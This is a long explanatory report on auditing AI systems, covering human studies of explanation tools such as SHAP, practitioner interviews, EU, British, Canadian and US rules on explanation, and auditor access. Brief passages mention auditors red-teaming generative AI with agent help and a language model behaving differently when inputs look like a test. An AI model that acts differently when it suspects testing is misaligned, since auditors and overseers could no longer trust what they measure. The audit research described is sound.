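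Yoo didn't test whether a human reviewer would notice. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that one would. In it, 71 auditors tried to make generative AI systems misbehave, with and without help from AI agents. The agents' help raised their average success rate from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent and led them to try a wider range of attacks. But the auditors often accepted the agents' judgements about what had happened, and the agents' draft reports, with little change. People who work this way aren't much of a safeguard against a draft that cites the wrong evidence.

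### Readable models and unusual cases

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, that tested the common assumption that a model is safer to use if its users can see how it works. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's coefficients as well as its predictions, and others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

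People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. Yet they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden. This cost them accuracy, because on ordinary flats the model was better than they were. The third experiment confirmed the result with another measure, called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

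Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the two groups.

More worryingly, in the first two experiments, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected a large pricing error less than people who could not. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. In the third experiment, where everyone had estimated the price before seeing the model, there was no such difference.

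Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd flat. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients were again worse at correcting the error. With it, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference. Such a message is easy to add, but the researchers already knew which flats were odd. A deployer would need software to recognise unusual cases, and the cases it missed would still be a risk.

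Readable models may still be useful to auditors despite these results. The researchers found the bathroom problem by reading the coefficients, and used it to design the trick question. Being able to read a model seems to help much more with looking for its faults than with pricing one flat after another. The experiments also used a single linear model and participants from the public who had little at stake.

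### How data scientists read the plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts whether someone has a high income. Some had SHAP plots to explain it, while others had an additive model whose curve for each feature they could view directly. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For instance, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values with the average.

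On average the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of doubt about a problem counted as finding it. Four of the 11 noticed something wrong with the ages, and only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three names. They were still confident, rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One of them saw the spike in income at 38 and commented: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another thought that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

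A survey then measured how well 197 data scientists, all of whom had access to a tutorial, understood the plots. At most 6 per cent could accurately explain what the scores on any type of plot meant, and about half didn't understand them at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

Kaur and colleagues also showed about half of the group scrambled plots, in which the least important features appeared as the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the rest of the group. But they were no more likely to voice a suspicion, and they rated the model just as ready for use, even though an explanation this wrong should stop a deployment.

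People read the additive model's curves more accurately and with less effort than the SHAP plots. They were also more sceptical of the model when the plots were scrambled. This supports Rudin's preference for models that people can read directly, although the two tools also draw their plots differently. People with more machine learning experience read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur (2024) cites several other studies, of practitioners and the public, in which people misused or over-trusted such tools.

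### More confidence, but not better decisions

Unlike the data scientists, who were judging a whole model, fraud analysts judge one transaction at a time. They are more like the people for whom many companies buy explanation software. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. It compared eight versions of SHAP, which differ in what they substitute for a missing feature, and included some cases with no explanation.

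None of the eight versions made people's decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made people more confident. That confidence does harm if it leads an analyst to skip a second check. If it doesn't affect what analysts do, the company has only paid for something that doesn't work. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection, so they had little commercial reason to look for this result.

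Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether standard measures of explanation quality could have predicted what people found helpful. They included a deletion test, much like the comprehensiveness test, and a measure of how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. Neither predicted well whether people found an explanation clear or felt confident in using it. A vendor's accurate fidelity or faithfulness score can therefore be a poor guide to how much the tool will help the staff who use it.

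Explanations sometimes improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people judged texts with a model's help. Explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive texts but did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative. The paper proposes that an explanation helps only if it contains useful information that people wouldn't otherwise have used. Most readers can already tell an angry review from a happy one, so highlighting the angry words helps them little, but they are much less sure what a fake review looks like.

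A deployer can use this to avoid wasting money on an explanation tool. Before buying one, the deployer can have staff decide a sample of cases without it, and then estimate how much better they could have done with the information it provides. According to *Explanations are a Means to an End*, such an analysis would have predicted the poor result for positive and negative texts before anyone ran the experiment. It may also explain the result with the fraud analysts, who could already see the details of each case, but nobody has tested that.

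### What practitioners report

Interviews can show how an organisation uses a tool beyond the hour or so that experiments measure. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance, most of them in Europe. The interviewees ranked accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and explained their order. They generally treated accuracy and compliance as requirements a system must meet before anyone discusses the rest. Ease of understanding then determined whether people would use the system. One developer said, "if I cannot communicate what I'm doing [...] no one will consume it".

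The same developer had shown SHAP plots to a bank's business staff, who didn't understand them because they were used to regression coefficients. So the developer translated each plot by hand into a simple description of whether a feature's effect was direct, inverse or more complicated. Others use language models to turn SHAP values into prose. Readers then don't need to interpret a plot, but this adds a step where the explanation can go wrong. One interviewee stressed that somebody has to keep checking the results manually.

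*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems or build audit tools, and catalogues 390 tools. More than 180 of the tools help set standards and more than 110 measure or explain a model's performance, but only 2 help communicate an audit's results. Auditors also had very little software for cleaning and organising data. One government auditor said that making sense of tables and columns was 90 per cent of the job.

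SHAP was the most popular performance tool in the catalogue, judged by activity on the software site GitHub. Yet several auditors doubted whether the popular methods were valid or reproducible. One pointed out that when a tool varies the inputs, the resulting combinations may not resemble any real person. This complaint is fair, since most of the altered census records in Burger's work were impossible. Another auditor, a journalist, preferred to analyse a system's outputs from outside the company, because outputs are what affect people.

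In both the interviews and the experiments, people found SHAP plots hard to understand. The bank's business staff had the same trouble as most of the data scientists in the survey. Different people also wanted different things. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Zöller and colleagues in which 36 people examined a system that builds models automatically. Subject-matter specialists and people with no special expertise prioritized a global surrogate, while machine-learning experts preferred to inspect the system's own steps. This is encouraging for surrogates as a way to communicate, but people's preference for an explanation is not evidence that they read it correctly.

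The finance professionals regard explanations that people find easy to understand as the way to get a system trusted and used. But in the experiments, explanations raised the fraud analysts' confidence without improving their decisions, and a short list of coefficients, which is what the bank's staff wanted, made people slower to doubt a bad prediction. A bank that judged explanations by whether staff liked and used them could therefore easily choose ones that make errors harder to catch.

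The experiments deserve more weight than the interviews here, because people who trust a tool too much don't know that they do and so can't report it. Evite and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss silent failures. But the experiments' evidence is also limited, because most of them involved short sessions, unfamiliar data and no consequences for a mistake. An organisation can get better evidence by slipping a few scrambled explanations, or evidence from the wrong case, into its normal reviews and counting how many its staff catch.

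Popularity also seems to mislead people. Some of the data scientists trusted SHAP because it was widely used, while some of the auditors who know these tools best doubt them. Downloads and GitHub stars show that a tool is easy to obtain and that others have tried it, but not that they understood its output.

Many of the auditors whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed wanted standard methods. An earlier survey of 152 practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues found that 62 per cent used existing tools, but only 7 per cent followed a standard framework for the whole audit. Two auditors can therefore easily use the same software differently. Standards would help, but Mahale's figures suggest that they would have to be very detailed, because analysts still reached different statements in 59 per cent of pairs when the most influential setting was held constant.

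## What laws and supervisors ask for, and how to match tools to systems

Auditors still lack detailed common standards, but many companies already have a legal duty to explain their AI systems. The rules mostly specify who should get an explanation and what it should cover, and they leave the method to the company.

### Who must explain what under the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring or university admissions. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. In the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops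 a system and puts it on the market.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. The table follows the amended text as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Provision | Who explains | To whom | What the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and certifying bodies | A technical file on the system's design, logic, parameters and performance |
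| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions on accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output |
| Article 14 | Provider | The people who oversee the system | What they need to understand its limits, interpret its output and overrule it |
| Article 86 | Deployer | A person whom a decision seriously affects | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

One explanation is unlikely to serve all these readers. An inspector can work through a long file about the whole model, so a global surrogate may help, but a refused applicant needs the reasons for a single decision.

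Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available, and that they stay aware of people's tendency to rely too much on that output. These two requirements can conflict. In the experiments with apartment prices, showing people a model's coefficients sometimes made them worse at correcting its large errors. A provider who adds an explanation to the screen should therefore test whether overseers still catch mistakes.

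Small and medium-sized companies can file a simplified version of the technical documentation, on a form that the European Commission has to produce. The amendment extends this option to companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category.

### When the duties start

The amendment postponed Articles 11, 13 and 14, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August.

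The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, so the right to an explanation appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the same date. But the amendment did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so a deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

Article 111 could limit the right for much longer. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterward. This exemption covers the whole Act except its list of prohibited practices, so it seems to include the right to an explanation in Article 86. A bank that bought a credit model in 2025 and never redesigned it might never owe applicants an explanation under the Act. Identical copies sold later would also be exempt. Systems intended for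 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they aren't redesigned. Courts may interpret these provisions more favorably to applicants, but deployers can't yet be sure whether they will.

Article 86 also applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. It therefore gives a patient no right to an explanation if the hospital's scan-reading software is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

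### The right to an explanation under data protection law

Applicants in the EU have an older right, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this right means in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated her as a poor risk.

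The court held that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

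An explanation of the procedure "actually applied" must be faithful to the model. A surrogate that predicts every refusal correctly but relies on income when the model uses address would not describe the procedure the lender applied. Querying the model directly also suits the court's suggestion about different data, because a lender can lower the debt figure in an application, run the model again and report whether the decision changes. Attributions can't in general show this, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved for SHAP and integrated gradients.

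The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It may therefore matter most when a person makes the final decision with a system's help, because the GDPR right mainly covers decisions made without real human involvement.

### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, worked out which explanation methods best suit each duty. They gave ten methods marks from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether the method names only features that matter, gives stable results and keeps its explanations short. They then decided which properties each article requires and sorted them into groups for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A method's mark for a group is

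Σ (legal weight × mark) / Σ legal weight

where the weight is 1 for a required property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for one that the article partly requires. The compliance score is the average of the group marks, divided by 5.

For example, under Article 86, SHAP gets 5 for faithfulness, 4 for robustness and 3 for complexity. The average is 4, so its score is 0.80. The table shows six of the methods. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to help fit a set of rules, Anchors finds a short rule under which the decision nearly always stays the same, and DiCE searches for altered cases that would get a different decision. Sovrano and colleagues publish the top three scores for each duty, and the others can be calculated from their marks and formula.

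| Method | Article 86 | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Anchors | 0.68 | 0.53 | Unsuitable |
| RuleSHAP | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| DiCE | 0.67 | 0.61 | Unsuitable |
| Surrogate decision tree | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.30 | Unsuitable |

"Unsuitable" means that the method explains single cases, while Article 11 requires a description of the whole system.

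These scores are expert judgements. ChatGPT drafted the marks, and the researchers revised every one after reviewing the literature. Sovrano and colleagues stress that the scores don't prove legal compliance. They found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the rankings, but they did not vary the marks, which matter more. SHAP has two marks of 5 for faithfulness, which apply to exact SHAP values. If the approximations that most software computes deserved a 3, SHAP's score under Article 86 would drop to 0.67, slightly below Anchors.

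Averaging scores also lets a method's strengths make up for a failure. Anchors ranks second under Article 86, although it has the lowest possible score for stability, which the researchers regard as mandatory. An applicant who asked twice might get two different rules, and keeping the rules short doesn't fix that. A legal requirement is usually a minimum, so a method that fails one should be excluded instead of losing a few points.

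The table is a reasonable guide to which methods to try first for a technical file. For a refused applicant, an altered case that the lender has checked on the real model fits the court's ruling better than SHAP values do, despite its lower score. The lender should also say how it chose that case, because there may be many others.

### Guidance in Britain and Canada

In 2020 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance describes surrogates as useful for diagnosing a model and exposing bias, but warns that a surrogate simple enough to understand often misses complicated relationships between features. It suggests R squared as a measure of how well the surrogate approximates the original. That is a reasonable measure, but a high R squared doesn't show that the surrogate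 reaches its outputs in the same way as the original. The guidance was never a binding code, and the regulator put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, so a company should check for a newer version before relying on it.

Canada's federal government requires more explanation when a decision could do more harm. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making makes federal institutions assess each system and assign it one of four impact levels, mainly according to how serious and how lasting its effects on people could be. As first issued in 2019, the directive asked for the following:

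- **Level I:** a general explanation of common results, for example on a web page.
- **Level II:** an explanation on request to anyone whom the institution refuses a benefit or service.
- **Levels III and IV:** an explanation with every refusal, without a request.

The government has since amended the directive several times. Etemad (2026) writes in *SCITUS* that institutions had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line with the latest version, and that a level III system also needs peer review. The directive doesn't bind private companies, which face a mix of federal and provincial laws.

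A scale like this saves effort on minor decisions. At its lower levels, though, an institution may hear little about a system that is often wrong, because people who don't know that a program contributed to their refusal are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

### Guidance for American banks

American bank supervisors consider both a model's complexity and its importance. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that two of them had issued in 2011 and the third had adopted in 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and the number of its assumptions. It combines inherent risk with materiality, which depends on how much business the model affects and what the bank uses it for. A bank may do little more than list and monitor an immaterial model. A material model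 needs rigorous testing and criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made.

The guidance allows a bank to check that a model's design is sound in different ways. For some models, the bank can examine the underlying theory. For others, it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with other models. This allows the use of surrogates and attributions, but the bank must also compare the model's outputs with real outcomes. That comparison can reveal a drop in accuracy that fidelity does not show, as with the Californian house prices.

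A bank that buys a model often can't see the vendor's code, data or methods. Under the guidance, the bank should still understand the model's design and performance, have someone validate it, and monitor the results. It therefore needs enough access to do this, either through the contract or by running its own tests.

The guidance leaves out generative AI and agents, which it describes as new and rapidly changing, as well as simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical basis. It probably covers a scorecard fitted to data, whose points anyone can add up, but it excludes a language model that summarises loan applications, which is far harder for a person to check. According to a footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for such tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, announced plans to ask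 for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

The new guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they may act on a violation of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Banks are now freer to choose their tools but have less official guidance on which to use.

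### How much access auditors can get

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors of powerful models need more than queries. With queries alone, an auditor can't examine the parts of a system separately, and may not be able to tell whether a model is safe or a filter is blocking its harmful answers. With the weights, the auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, which is much faster than guessing. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. Documents and training data help the auditor decide where to look for problems. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies worried about theft let auditors work through special interfaces or in secure facilities, so the weights never leave the company.

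Tests on models with planted flaws support part of this argument. In those tests, tools for reading a model's internals often added little to what an auditor could learn by prompting the model. The case for white-box access is stronger when the auditor uses it to intervene on the model, such as by training it further or steering it, than when the auditor only reads a description of its activations.

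The AI Act gives some authorities more access than auditors usually have. Under Article 92, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to check compliance or investigate serious risks. Once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, national authorities will be able to demand documents and logs from providers, who will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs can help people reconstruct what an agent did.

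When a company builds a high-risk system on another company's model, the amended Act also requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs to comply. This could help a company that turns a purchased language model into a recruitment tool. A deployer who buys the finished tool can rely only on the provider's instructions and whatever the contract adds.

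A 2026 proposal for auditing developers of the most capable models defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and level 4 is continuous verification meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The proposal recommends level 1 as a baseline for all such developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Stating the level would help readers, because "independently audited" can describe either a few weeks of queries or years of work inside a company. However, a higher level makes an audit's findings more reliable only on the questions the auditors asked.

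Outside assessors can also work inside a company by agreement, but the company then controls what they see and may control what they publish. If it can redact their reports, it can remove evidence that readers need to judge the conclusions. A report should at least show where the company removed something and whether the assessors would have reached the same conclusion without it. If the company can delay publication, deployers are affected most, because they may adopt a model before they can read about its faults.

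### Matching tools to five kinds of system

The table suggests a starting point for an auditor or a deployer who doesn't yet suspect a particular fault. Someone who already has a specific question, such as whether a lender treats men and women alike, should first test the decisions directly.

| System | Least access needed | First tool | Check that the tool needs | What not to claim from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
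| Scorecard | The card and some past decisions | Reading the card | Recalculate past decisions to confirm that the company really uses this card | That the card is fair, or the only good one |
| Boosted trees | Unlimited queries and realistic cases | A short surrogate tree, plus a script that varies one or two inputs at a time | Fidelity and signed errors for each group, and a query to the model for each reason the tree gives | That the model has no other reasons or faults |
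| Vendor's model behind an interface | Queries, and the deployer's own records of outcomes | Pairs of cases that differ in one detail, and a comparison of scores with outcomes | Realistic cases, and the same tests again after every update | Why the score is high, if the model may use data that the deployer can't see |
| Language model | Repeated answers to chosen prompts | An investigator agent to find problems, then edits to the prompt to find causes | Many answers to each version, a comparison with a clean model where possible, and a person to read the transcripts | That a behaviour never occurs, or what the model was thinking |
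| Agent | Complete logs of its actions and their results | A step-by-step check of the log against the user's requirements | Independent records of what happened, and a person to check a sample of the labels | What the agent intended, or that it behaves the same outside tests |

The scorecard needs the least technical skill, but a lender could use one card and show the auditor another. The auditor can detect this by recalculating past decisions. To check whether the scores are right, the lender has to compare them with what borrowers did later.

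For boosted trees, the surrogate and the script make up for each other's weaknesses. A script is good at finding the kinds of fault its designers expect. A surrogate can show a pattern nobody thought to test, but it may suggest the wrong reason for it. If the surrogate refuses applicants with low incomes, for example, the auditor can test whether income is the reason by raising some of those incomes and seeing whether the real model's decisions change.

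A vendor's model may be no more complex than boosted trees, but the deployer knows less about it and, as with COMPAS, may not see all the data it uses. A hospital can still measure how often a vendor's model is wrong on the hospital's own patients. It should also keep a fixed set of test cases and run them through the model regularly, because the vendor may update the model without saying so.

White-box tools aren't first in the table for language models because they often added little in tests. They are worth adding when prompts can't settle a question, such as whether the model recognised that it was being tested. An auditor who uses them should first check whether the tool works on similar models where the answer is known, and should repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings.

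An agent's log is the best place to start because it records actions that the auditor can verify. For example, a refund in the log should also appear in the payment system. Access to the underlying language model's weights wouldn't show whether the refund arrived. The auditor can also test an explanation of a failure by replaying the task with one detail changed.

### What should set the depth of an audit

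The Federal Reserve bases the rigour of testing on a system's complexity and materiality. Requirements depend mainly on impact under Canada's directive, and on what people use a system for under the AI Act. In practice, the depth of an audit often depends on how much access the company gives the auditors.

Stakes are the best basis, because they determine how small a fault an auditor can afford to miss. Suppose a fault affects a share p of all decisions and the auditor checks n decisions at random. Then

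chance of missing the fault = (1 − p)ⁿ

To have only a 5 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects a share p of decisions, an auditor needs to check about 3/p random decisions. A fault that affects 1 decision in 100 takes about 300 checks, and one that affects 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If a lender makes two million decisions a year, the rarer fault would affect 200 people. It may be worth finding if they could lose their homes, but not if they would only get the wrong newsletter.

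Complexity doesn't appear in this formula, so a scorecard for mortgages can deserve a deeper audit than a language model that suggests recipes. But the formula assumes that the auditor can recognise a faulty decision and that the sample resembles real use, and both are harder to achieve with complex systems. A person can check a scorecard's total in seconds, while checking an AI agent's work on a legal contract may take hours. A representative sample is also hard to get if a language model behaves differently when its inputs look like a test. Complexity therefore affects which tools an auditor needs and how much work each check takes.

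The Federal Reserve considers a model's complexity because complex models have more ways to go wrong. That justifies examining them more closely than simple models when the stakes are equal, but it doesn't justify neglecting simple ones, since a wrong number on a scorecard affects everyone it applies to. A bank could also make each of its models look simple by dividing one task among several. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve partly addresses this by asking banks to consider how their models depend on one another.

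Developers of general-purpose models don't know all the uses their customers will find, so they have to audit for the worst uses they can reasonably foresee. A deployer knows the actual use and can choose how deeply to audit for it, but shouldn't assume that the developer's audit covered it. For example, a developer may have tested a model thoroughly for help with cyberattacks without ever testing whether its outputs are fair to tenants.

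Limited access is a reason for auditors to claim less, but it doesn't justify a shallower audit of a high-stakes system. Suppose a vendor lets a hospital query a model but gives it no other access. The hospital can report the model's error rate on its own patients, but it can't say whether the training data included enough children. If it needs to know that, it can ask the vendor for the data or test the model on many more children. Until it has an answer, it can avoid using the model on children's scans. Similarly, the Federal Reserve suggests that a bank limit a model's use or monitor it more closely when the bank urgently needs the model before finishing validation.
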